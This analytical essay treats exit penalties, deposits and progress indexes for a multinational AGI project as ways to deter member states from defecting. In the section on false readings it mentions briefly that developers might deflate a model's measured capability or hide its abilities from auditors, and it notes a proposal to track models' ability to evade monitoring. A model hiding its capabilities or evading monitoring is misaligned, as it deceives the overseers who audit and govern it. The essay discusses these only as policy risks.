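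*Demonstrating Restraint* makes the same point with a formal model in its appendices. Country A is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from dominating country B, or aggressive, in which case it gains V. B doesn't know which. A first chooses a signal of cost m. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c. If B holds back, A acquires its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. If A refrains, it gets zero, before subtracting any cost of the signal.

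With tied hands, an aggressive A gets V − m if it dominates B and zero if it refrains, so it refrains only if

V ≤ m

This is the condition at the start of this section, with V as the exit gain and m as a penalty that A is certain to pay. A deposit gives the same result, because A loses m if it dominates B and recovers it otherwise. With a sunk or instalment cost, A gets V − m if it dominates B and −m if it refrains. Since A loses m either way, the cost doesn't affect its choice, and an aggressive A always dominates B.

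The model also shows why signing a treaty reveals so little about a government's plans. Suppose V is 100, m is 60 and c is 10. An aggressive A that refused the penalty would face a war and lose 10. If accepting the penalty calmed B, A could wait, dominate B anyway and keep 40. It would therefore sign whatever a restrained government would sign, and B would not be reassured because it knows this. The appendices find an exception if an aggressive government would rather fight now than leave its future advantage unused, but m would then have to be at least V + c, or 110, which is even more than is needed to deter it.

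Likewise, a member of a joint project who already planned to leave in the final months would willingly accept a penalty smaller than its eventual gain from leaving. Its partners could learn whether it planned to leave only by seeing how it reacted to a penalty large enough to stop it.

Patell and Guest add a type shift problem, in which a restrained government may become aggressive because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. In their last appendix, this shift happens with probability p, and B holds back from war only if p is no greater than B's loss from war (c) divided by its loss from domination. If B would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it goes to war when the chance of a shift is above 10%.

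That result assumes that the new government would break the promise. If m is at least V for an aggressive government too, a change of type makes no difference, which is a good argument for a penalty that doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. The members would have to set it high enough to deter the most ambitious government that might take office before the project ends. In the running example, if a new government valued sole possession at 150 and its share still at 25, deterring it would take a penalty of 125.

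Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to promise when everyone is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They are more hopeful under realistic uncertainty, because an adversary with doubts needs only enough reassurance to make war a bad choice. Partners in a joint project start from a better position than these adversaries, because the partners already hold part of the machinery and can write penalties into the founding agreement.

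### What a rising power can credibly promise

Patell and Guest's power shift problem builds on work by the political scientist Robert Powell. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell asks why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over, so that some peaceful division would always leave both sides better off. His answer is that the side growing stronger may be unable to commit to respecting that division later.

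Let M₁ and M₂ be what the two sides could each secure by force, starting from a given date, and let B be the total value of everything they have to divide, now and in future. Side 1 is growing stronger. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

where δ is the weight the two sides give to the next period compared with this one. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is what they save by not fighting.

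Suppose war would destroy 20% of a territory's value, side 1 has a 30% chance of winning now, and both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present. If side 2 fights now, it can expect 70% of what remains, which is 56% of the original value. If side 1's chance rises to 60%, side 1 will later insist on at least 48%, leaving side 2 with no more than 52%, so side 2 prefers to fight now. With these numbers, the agreement fails if side 1's chance of winning rises by more than 25 percentage points in a single step.

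Side 1 would promise side 2 more than 52% to prevent the war. But once side 1 is stronger, it could take 48% by force, so side 2 won't believe a promise to accept less. Powell mentions several reasons why such promises don't bind, including that no authority stands above states and that one Congress can't bind another. The second reason would apply to an American promise to stay in a joint project, as Britain discovered when Congress passed the McMahon Act.

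The same reasoning also explains the figure of 75. On the last day of the running example, a member can leave, take the whole 100 and pay the penalty. It will never accept less than 100 minus the penalty, so it can credibly promise its partners no more than the penalty. They are counting on 75 between them, but a penalty of 30 would guarantee them only 30.

A penalty that is too small could therefore hurt the partners even if nobody leaves. The strongest member could threaten to leave and demand 70 for staying, much as the United States renegotiated with Britain after 1945. The partners might foresee this and withdraw their help early, just as, in Powell's account, a declining state fights before it grows weaker.

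### Handing something over beforehand

If partners can't trust a future winner to pay, they can ask for payment in advance. In *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, Gerber and Wichardt (2007) work out how this could be done for agreements such as climate treaties, where no world government can collect fines.

Their scheme has two stages. Each country first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If any country refuses, those that paid get their money back and no agreement takes effect. If all pay, each then decides whether to contribute what it promised, and those that do recover their deposits. The institution keeps the deposit of any country that breaks its promise, so it never has to seize anything.

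Suppose each of four countries has promised to contribute 10 towards cleaner air, and every unit contributed is worth 0.4 to each of them. A country that breaks its promise keeps 10 but loses 4 in benefits, so it gains 6. If it would also forfeit a deposit of more than 6, contributing is the better choice, whatever the others do. Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested a scheme of this type in the laboratory in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, but they did not test whether a deposit could deter a country from defecting for a prize that might transform its power.

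A deposit makes collection much easier, but a country can pledge only what it has. In the clean-air example, each country needs at least 16 to cover its contribution and its deposit. Gerber and Wichardt warn that an agreement can fail because its goals are too ambitious for its members' budgets. They suggest working in small steps and returning the deposits after each one. That suits a public good produced gradually, but in an AI project most of the temptation to defect comes in the last step.

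The required deposit could be much larger than a country's contribution to the project. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and thinks governments might find even that politically difficult to fund. Suppose a joint project costs $1 trillion and produces a prize worth $10 trillion. The United States would contribute $520 billion for its 52% share. It would also have to deposit $4.8 trillion, more than nine times its contribution, to cover its largest possible exit gain. If the prize were worth more than everything a country owned, the country could not deposit enough to cover it.

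A deposit requirement can also keep out members that pose no threat. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that requiring people to prove they have enough assets before they take up a risky activity can improve decisions, but may also exclude people with few assets who ought to take part. New Zealand, for example, might be unable to afford a deposit designed for the United States, even though it would have almost no chance of finishing the project alone. The deposit should therefore depend on what each member could do by itself.

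Patell and Guest raise two problems with deposits besides choosing the amount. One is when to return them. If members get their money back as soon as the system is finished, any of them can then leave without losing it. The holder would need to keep the deposits until leaving no longer offered much advantage, perhaps because every member had its own working copy of the system.

The other problem is that a country with very powerful AI might take its deposit back. To prevent this, the holder could destroy the assets as soon as the country broke its promise. The country would then have to overpower its partners and seize the deposit at the same moment, which is harder than doing either alone. This works only for assets the holder can destroy. A bank balance in the country's own currency may also be worth little to the holder if the country stops honouring it.

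### Collateral that keeps its value

The choice of asset may matter more than its current price. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could place large numbers of AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, because the country would benefit from them while the host kept the power to seize or destroy them. They should also stay useful after transformative AI arrives, because AI needs hardware to run on. But a country that had won the race to transformative AI could build more chips, so losing the original stock might only delay that country.

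Patell and Guest's other suggestion is to pledge things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A government might care a great deal about losing the original Declaration of Independence, however rich it became. That loss seems unlikely to outweigh a decisive advantage over every other country, but it might add something to a penalty that was already nearly large enough.

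Quek provides some evidence that people take recoverable costs seriously. In 2017 experiments with 1,707 American adults, all four kinds of signal made a government's threat more believable when their costs were high. Recoverable costs, which Quek calls reducible, were the only kind that helped even when they were low. However, the threats were to go to war, and a government recovered its costs by fighting, as when it has built bomb shelters beforehand. Under Patell and Guest's version, a government recovers its costs by holding back. The experiments also measured observers' beliefs, whereas a deposit in a joint project has to change a government's behavior.

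A member could instead give up some of its ability to finish alone. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) replies to Powell that a rising state can surrender capabilities before they make its promises unbelievable. When states in the model can bargain over the sources of their strength as well as over territory, they never fight, however fast power would otherwise have shifted. Chadefaux's examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones were destroyed, partly to calm British fears of the growing American fleet.

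For a joint project, this means arrangements such as splitting the weights and placing machines abroad, which also make the penalty easier to collect. If q can never rise above 0.55, a penalty of 67 is enough, even if only failed leavers pay it. The required penalty rises to 275 if the limit on q is 0.8, and no penalty is large enough if q has no limit.

Chadefaux recognises that some kinds of power are hard to trade. A state can't give up its engineers' knowledge the way it can scrap a warship. Some capabilities also arrive all at once, like a first nuclear weapon, so a state may be unable to surrender just enough to reassure the others. Model weights are similarly hard to divide, since half a copy may be worth almost nothing compared with a complete one. And when the same asset brings both wealth and power, a state may lose more by giving it up than it gains from the agreement. For example,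 a country might refuse to keep its best chips abroad because its economy depends on them.

### Caution and doubt

The exit gain may be smaller than the running example assumes, because governments often prefer a secure share to a gamble with the same average value. Suppose a member's satisfaction rises with the square root of what it gets, so that 100 is only twice as good as 25. Without a penalty, the member then leaves when its chance of finishing alone passes one half, about eight months before completion instead of 17.

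This caution fades as success becomes certain. On the last day, leaving is no longer a gamble, and a member that can take 100 will do so unless the penalty leaves it with 25 or less. The penalty must still be 75 if it comes out of the prize, since a government that puts little value on an extra 75 won't much mind losing it again. The threat of losing something different in kind, such as an alliance or the safety of its cities, does deter such a government. That loss would need to matter to it only as much as the difference between 25 and 100, which may not be very much.

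Doubt about winning helps in a more lasting way. The discussion so far has assumed that the country that finishes first gains sole possession of transformative AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that there is no threshold that gives the first country to cross it such an advantage. The size of the capability gap matters, so reaching artificial superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. Former partners with nearly the same system might likewise stay close behind a country that leaves the project.

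Suppose a member leaving on the last day has an even chance of dominating its partners, and otherwise ends up with the 25 it would have had by staying. Its expected gain from leaving falls from 75 to 37.5. If its partners can collect a penalty whenever it fails to dominate them, but never when it succeeds, they also have an even chance of collecting, and a penalty of 75 is enough. But if the member is 90% sure it would dominate, its expected gain is 67.5 and the chance of collecting is only one in ten, so the penalty has to be 675.

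For the United States, with 52% of the equity, the corresponding figures are 48 and 432. The same treaty could therefore deter the American government from leaving if it doubted it could dominate its former partners, but might not if it felt sure it could.

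## Should the penalty rise with the project's progress?

A fixed penalty has to be large enough to deter defection on the project's last day, so on most earlier days it is far larger than necessary. In the running example, a government that pulled out two years before completion to save money would pay 75, three times what its share was worth, even though it could not yet gain anything by trying to finish alone. A scaled penalty would change with the exit gain.

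### The smallest schedule that works

Assume for now that the partners are certain to collect. With t years of work left, the smallest penalty that deters a member is equal to its exit gain:

penalty = 100e^(−t) − 25, or zero if that is negative

The members impose no penalty until about 17 months before completion. The penalty then rises to 12 with one year left, 36 with six months left, 53 with three months left and 75 at completion.

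A rising penalty makes joining less risky. Suppose a government would get nothing by staying out, but fears that a later government will abandon the project in its early years for domestic reasons. Under a fixed penalty of 75, joining is worth 25 if the country stays and −75 if it pulls out, so the government should refuse if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 25%. Under the schedule, an early withdrawal carries no penalty, so this fear gives the government no reason to refuse.

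Under this schedule, however, any doubt about its partners would tip a member towards leaving. After the penalty, a leaver can always expect 25, the same as it would get by staying if all its partners stayed. In the harsher case, where members left behind get nothing, adding 10 to the penalty on every date would lower the value of leaving to 15. A member would then stay if it saw at least a 60% chance that all its partners would. Adding 25 would be enough even if it didn't trust them at all. The penalty would then be 14 two years before completion and 100 at the end.

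The extra amount should stay constant, because a penalty that rises faster than the exit gain pushes hesitant members out early. Suppose the members set the penalty at twice the exit gain to be safe. Leaving is then worth 25 at the 17-month mark, 13 with a year left and −11 with six months left. A member that sees a 10% chance of having to leave at six months can expect 21.4 if it waits, so it does better to leave at the 17-month mark. A fixed penalty never creates this rush, because waiting doesn't make leaving worse.

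### Steps, delays and jumps

A treaty would probably raise the penalty in steps. Suppose it rises with one year, six months and three months left, and the members set each step by the exit gain on the day it begins. The penalty between one year and six months is then 11.8. By the last day of that period the exit gain is 35.7, so a member that leaves just before the next rise comes out 23.9 ahead. Each step therefore has to cover the exit gain on its last day, which requires a penalty of at least 35.7 from one year, 52.9 from six months and 75 from three months. With fewer steps, the penalty is higher than necessary for longer, and a single step is the same as the fixed penalty. If a departing member keeps its access during its notice period, the treaty should set the penalty by the date that access ends.

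Measuring progress late causes the same shortfall. The table compares the penalty needed with the penalty the members would charge under two faulty indexes. One runs three months behind, and the other is accurate up to the 17-month mark but registers only half of the progress after that.

| Time left | Penalty needed | Index three months behind | Index that misses half of later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
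| 1 year | 11.8 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 6 months | 35.7 | 22.2 | 13.9 |
| 3 months | 52.9 | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| At completion | 75 | 52.9 | 25 |

If members know that the index runs three months late, they can allow for the delay by charging the penalty set for a date three months ahead. They can also shorten the delay by testing models during training. Waiting for a model's release would delay the index by the whole time between building the model and releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh found that this kind of lag makes restraint harder to sustain between rival firms. Progress that the index never registers is harder to correct for, because members may not know they are missing it.

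A sudden jump in capability is worse still. Suppose the members believe that a year of work remains, and then a training run shows that only three months remain. The exit gain rises from 11.8 to 52.9 that day. A formula in the treaty could immediately raise the sum owed, but the members could hardly collect another 41 in deposits before someone who had seen the result decided to leave. To be safe, they would have to hold enough in deposits before each run to cover the best result it might produce. If any run might finish the project, they would have to hold 75 from the start, which would make the penalty fixed rather than scaled.

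### What could the members measure?

The right penalty depends on q, each member's chance of finishing alone, which no existing index measures. The available indexes measure how capable models are or how much computing power went into them. The members would have to convert those measurements into time remaining and then into a chance of success for each member, which would differ between the United States and New Zealand.

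Training compute is the easiest measure of progress to check, because governments can count chips and the project would keep records of its training runs. Forethought already uses it for the 10^27 FLOP limit on outside training. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute, which Epoch AI tracks as software efficiency, and an index based only on compute would miss these gains. Forethought's draft treaty lets the project change its threshold for this reason. Since the list of major decisions doesn't include such a change, the United States could presumably make it alone. If the exit penalty depended on compute in the same way, the United States, the member most likely to leave, could influence its own penalty.

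Benchmark scores are closer to what the members care about. Single benchmarks go out of date as models master them, so Epoch AI combines many into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, speeding up in April 2024. If a project's members had scheduled increases in the penalty using the earlier trend, the penalty would soon have been too low. Tying the penalty to an index avoids that error, provided the index reflects the faster progress.

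Another option is to tie the penalty to the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long people took. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ministers could easily understand a treaty that raised the penalty when AI could do research unaided that takes people a month.

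Models improve fastest at work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes more judgment, its staff found none of the results useful. An index made up mostly of checkable tasks could therefore overstate progress in the research it is supposed to track. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

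If task lengths double every four months, a 33-fold overestimate amounts to about 20 months of progress. Members who relied on such an extrapolation would charge the full penalty of 75 while 20 months of work remained, before anyone had a reason to defect. That would be safe, but it would remove the advantage of scaling the penalty. Naam's criticism applies more to extrapolations than to METR's own tests. But in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

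An expert committee could weigh evidence that no single test captures. Forethought's draft would use one, if necessary, to decide when the project has reached AGI. A scaled penalty would need such a ruling at every stage, and a large sum would depend on each ruling. The draft doesn't specify who appoints the committee. If appointing it is an ordinary decision, the United States could choose its members. Microsoft and OpenAI tried an independent panel for their AGI clause and abandoned the clause six months later.

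### The debate over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different yardstick for limits on AI development, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text. The model's loss, L, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct continuation of each piece of text, and its perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as someone guessing between eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better.

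Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models in this way and use the results in shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up.

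Perplexity would suit a joint project better than it suits rival companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on a developer's data, training methods and tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. This makes companies hard to compare, but members of one project would follow a single series of models. They could also agree on a test text and keep it secret. The choice of text may not matter much, since Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, got nearly the same results with code, web pages and a mixture of other material.

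The main weakness of perplexity as a limit is that it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to solve problems. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this in the company's 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives Kaplan's example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives another of Kaplan's examples. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

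Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. An exit penalty based on perplexity would hardly have risen in that time, although the models became far more useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes it as plausible that reinforcement learning and similar methods could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, perplexity might not change at all during a project's last stage, when the temptation to defect is greatest.

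Ivanov estimated how much progress the measure leaves out, using 19 open-weight models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress did not depend on lower perplexity. For a joint project, this could mean that the members would charge 25 on the day of completion instead of 75, as the last column of the table above shows. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading proprietary models.

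In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Progress that would have taken two years at the old rate now takes less than three and a half months. If a project collected deposits twice a year, all of that progress could happen between two collections.

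There are several possible explanations, with different consequences for a penalty:

- A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that two years of ordinary research may have come together in one model, after OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining. In that case perplexity had long understated what the company's researchers knew.
- METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. This might explain why neither ECI nor METR's own index shows the same break.
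- The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

Of the explanations, unused research is the most worrying for a joint project, because a departing member could take the unused methods with it. Larsen and colleagues expect a limit on perplexity to produce the same kind of stockpile of unused methods, like the banned algorithms under Plan A.

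It is also unclear what level of perplexity would mean a project was nearly finished. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. The members could tell that a new model was better than the last one, but they couldn't tell how many months of work remained.

One of Kaplan's suggested additions, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, would help with that. Kaplan would also track overall capability and the ability to evade monitoring. If a year of work remains at the current pace and AI then doubles the pace, six months remain, and the penalty should be 36 instead of 12. Newsroom America reports that a METR study found AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

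The members could use several measures of progress and set the penalty by whichever shows the least time left. The penalty would sometimes be too high, but near the end that is the safer mistake. Too high a penalty hurts only a member leaving for ordinary reasons, while one that is too low may break up the project. A member that wanted to hide progress would also have to distort all the measures. But with enough measures, one would usually overstate progress, and the members would be close to charging a fixed penalty again.

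### Who would gain from a false reading?

A member that plans to leave wants the project to look less advanced than it is. If three months of work remain but the index shows a year, the member's penalty falls from 53 to 12. That reduction of 41 is more than its whole share in the project is worth. A country that controls the contractor would be in the best position to arrange this.

Lowering a measured score may be easy. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual tokenizer or training method was a trick or a legitimate choice. Larsen and colleagues suggest letting auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly retrain the model to reveal abilities the developer has hidden.

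Loyal members might also prefer a low reading of the project's progress, because it would keep their deposits small. Few of them would have a strong reason to challenge it until somebody left. Those with an incentive to exaggerate progress are mainly contractors paid for reaching milestones, or small partners that want the United States to face a heavier penalty.

Even an honest developer may not want to share the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was protecting information that could help other developers. The members of a joint project would own its results together, so they would have less reason to withhold them from one another. But a member thinking of leaving would find an accurate progress report very useful in choosing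 when to go.

### Why the members might change the terms

Suppose the members mistakenly charge a penalty of only 11.8 until six months before completion. The day before the penalty rises, one member threatens to leave, which would gain it 23.9. Its three partners' prospects would fall from 25 to 13.1 each, a combined loss of 35.7. Any payment between 23.9 and 35.7 would leave both sides better off than a departure, so the threat would probably succeed. Each increase in a badly designed schedule would give members an opportunity to make this kind of demand.

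A well-designed schedule removes the profit from leaving, but the members may still agree to weaken it. A government facing an election might ask to postpone a large deposit. Its partners could accept a short delay to avoid a quarrel, especially since nobody would gain by leaving yet. After a few such delays, the project could reach its last months with a penalty meant for a much earlier stage.

Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, the United States could block any penalty increase that needed an amendment, but it could not cancel an automatic increase on its own. That is a good reason to write the whole schedule of increases into the original treaty. The protection would be weak, though, if a simple majority could still change the index or replace the committee responsible for it.

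Under Forethought's draft, the members would also renegotiate the interim treaty and replace it within five years of reaching AGI. The penalty would have to stay at its highest level until the new terms took effect. Otherwise a member could wait for the old schedule to expire and then leave with the finished system.

### Schedules, shares and deposits

A schedule of fixed sums is the simplest way to write a rising penalty. It costs loyal members nothing, and if the increases are automatic, no further votes are needed. But like a single fixed penalty, it is too small if the prize is larger than expected.

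The members could instead set the penalty as a share of the whole project's value, so that the penalty would double if the value doubled. In the running example, the share would be q − 0.25, which is 12% with a year left, 36% with six months left and 75% at completion.

They would then need a way to value the project. Forethought's staged equity sales might provide one, since companies could buy some of the equity. The price would reflect what investors expected to earn from a share, but it would leave out most of the military value of being the technology's sole owner.

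The price would also fall when investors expected a member to leave. If they thought there was a 50% chance that one member would leave, win and make everyone else's shares worthless, the price would halve, and a penalty of 75 would fall to 37.5 just when the project needed it most. Basing the penalty on the highest price so far would prevent this, but a speculative bubble could then leave the penalty far too high.

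Each member would leave a deposit with the partners and add to it before getting access to the next stage of work. In the running example, it would pay 11.8 at the 17-month mark, another 23.9 with a year left, 17.2 with six months left and 22.1 with three months left, for a total of 75. A member that refused to pay would receive no more results. It could still leave with what it already knew, but the deposit it had already paid would cover the gain from doing so. A refusal would also warn the others while they still had time to respond.

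Paying in stages costs much less than depositing everything at the start. If the project lasts five years and a government borrows at 4% a year, a deposit of 75 for the whole period would cost 15 in interest, more than half the value of the member's share. The staged deposits would cost about 2.

The last payment could still be very large. In the earlier example, the prize is worth $10 trillion and the United States holds 52% of the equity. Its exit gain is $0.9 trillion with six months left, $2.6 trillion with three months left and $4.8 trillion at completion. Before the final three months, it would have to add $2.2 trillion to its deposit, over four times its original contribution to the project. If Congress refused, the partners would have to either halt the project shortly before it succeeded or let the United States continue without paying.

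Staged deposits work well for a member that depends on its partners for access, but the United States might be able to carry on without its partners, using the machines and staff it already had. The partners could withhold the next stage only if the project needed something they controlled, such as their parts of the encrypted weights.

### When only failed leavers pay

A penalty that rises with the project's progress avoids charging early leavers heavily and makes countries more willing to join. Setting it as a share of the project's value also lets it keep up if the prize outgrows its first estimate, provided the valuation is sound. Neither change makes a country pay if it leaves and wins. If the partners can collect only from members that leave and fail, the smallest schedule of rising penalties is worse than a fixed penalty.

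The expected penalty is then the chance of failure times the exit gain:

(1 − q) × (100q − 25)

The expected penalty is smaller than the exit gain on every date after the 17-month mark, so the schedule stops deterring members as soon as they have any reason to leave. The expected penalty peaks at about 14, between five and six months before completion, then falls to zero as the leaver becomes certain to win. A fixed penalty of 75, collected on the same terms, would deter members until 6.7 months before completion.

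Raising the scheduled penalties to allow for this would require the same impossibly large sums that a fixed penalty needs near the end. Deposits are more likely to work, since the holder already has the payment when the member leaves. But the holder would have to receive the final 22 before the last three months of work began, in a form that the winner could not take back or easily replace.
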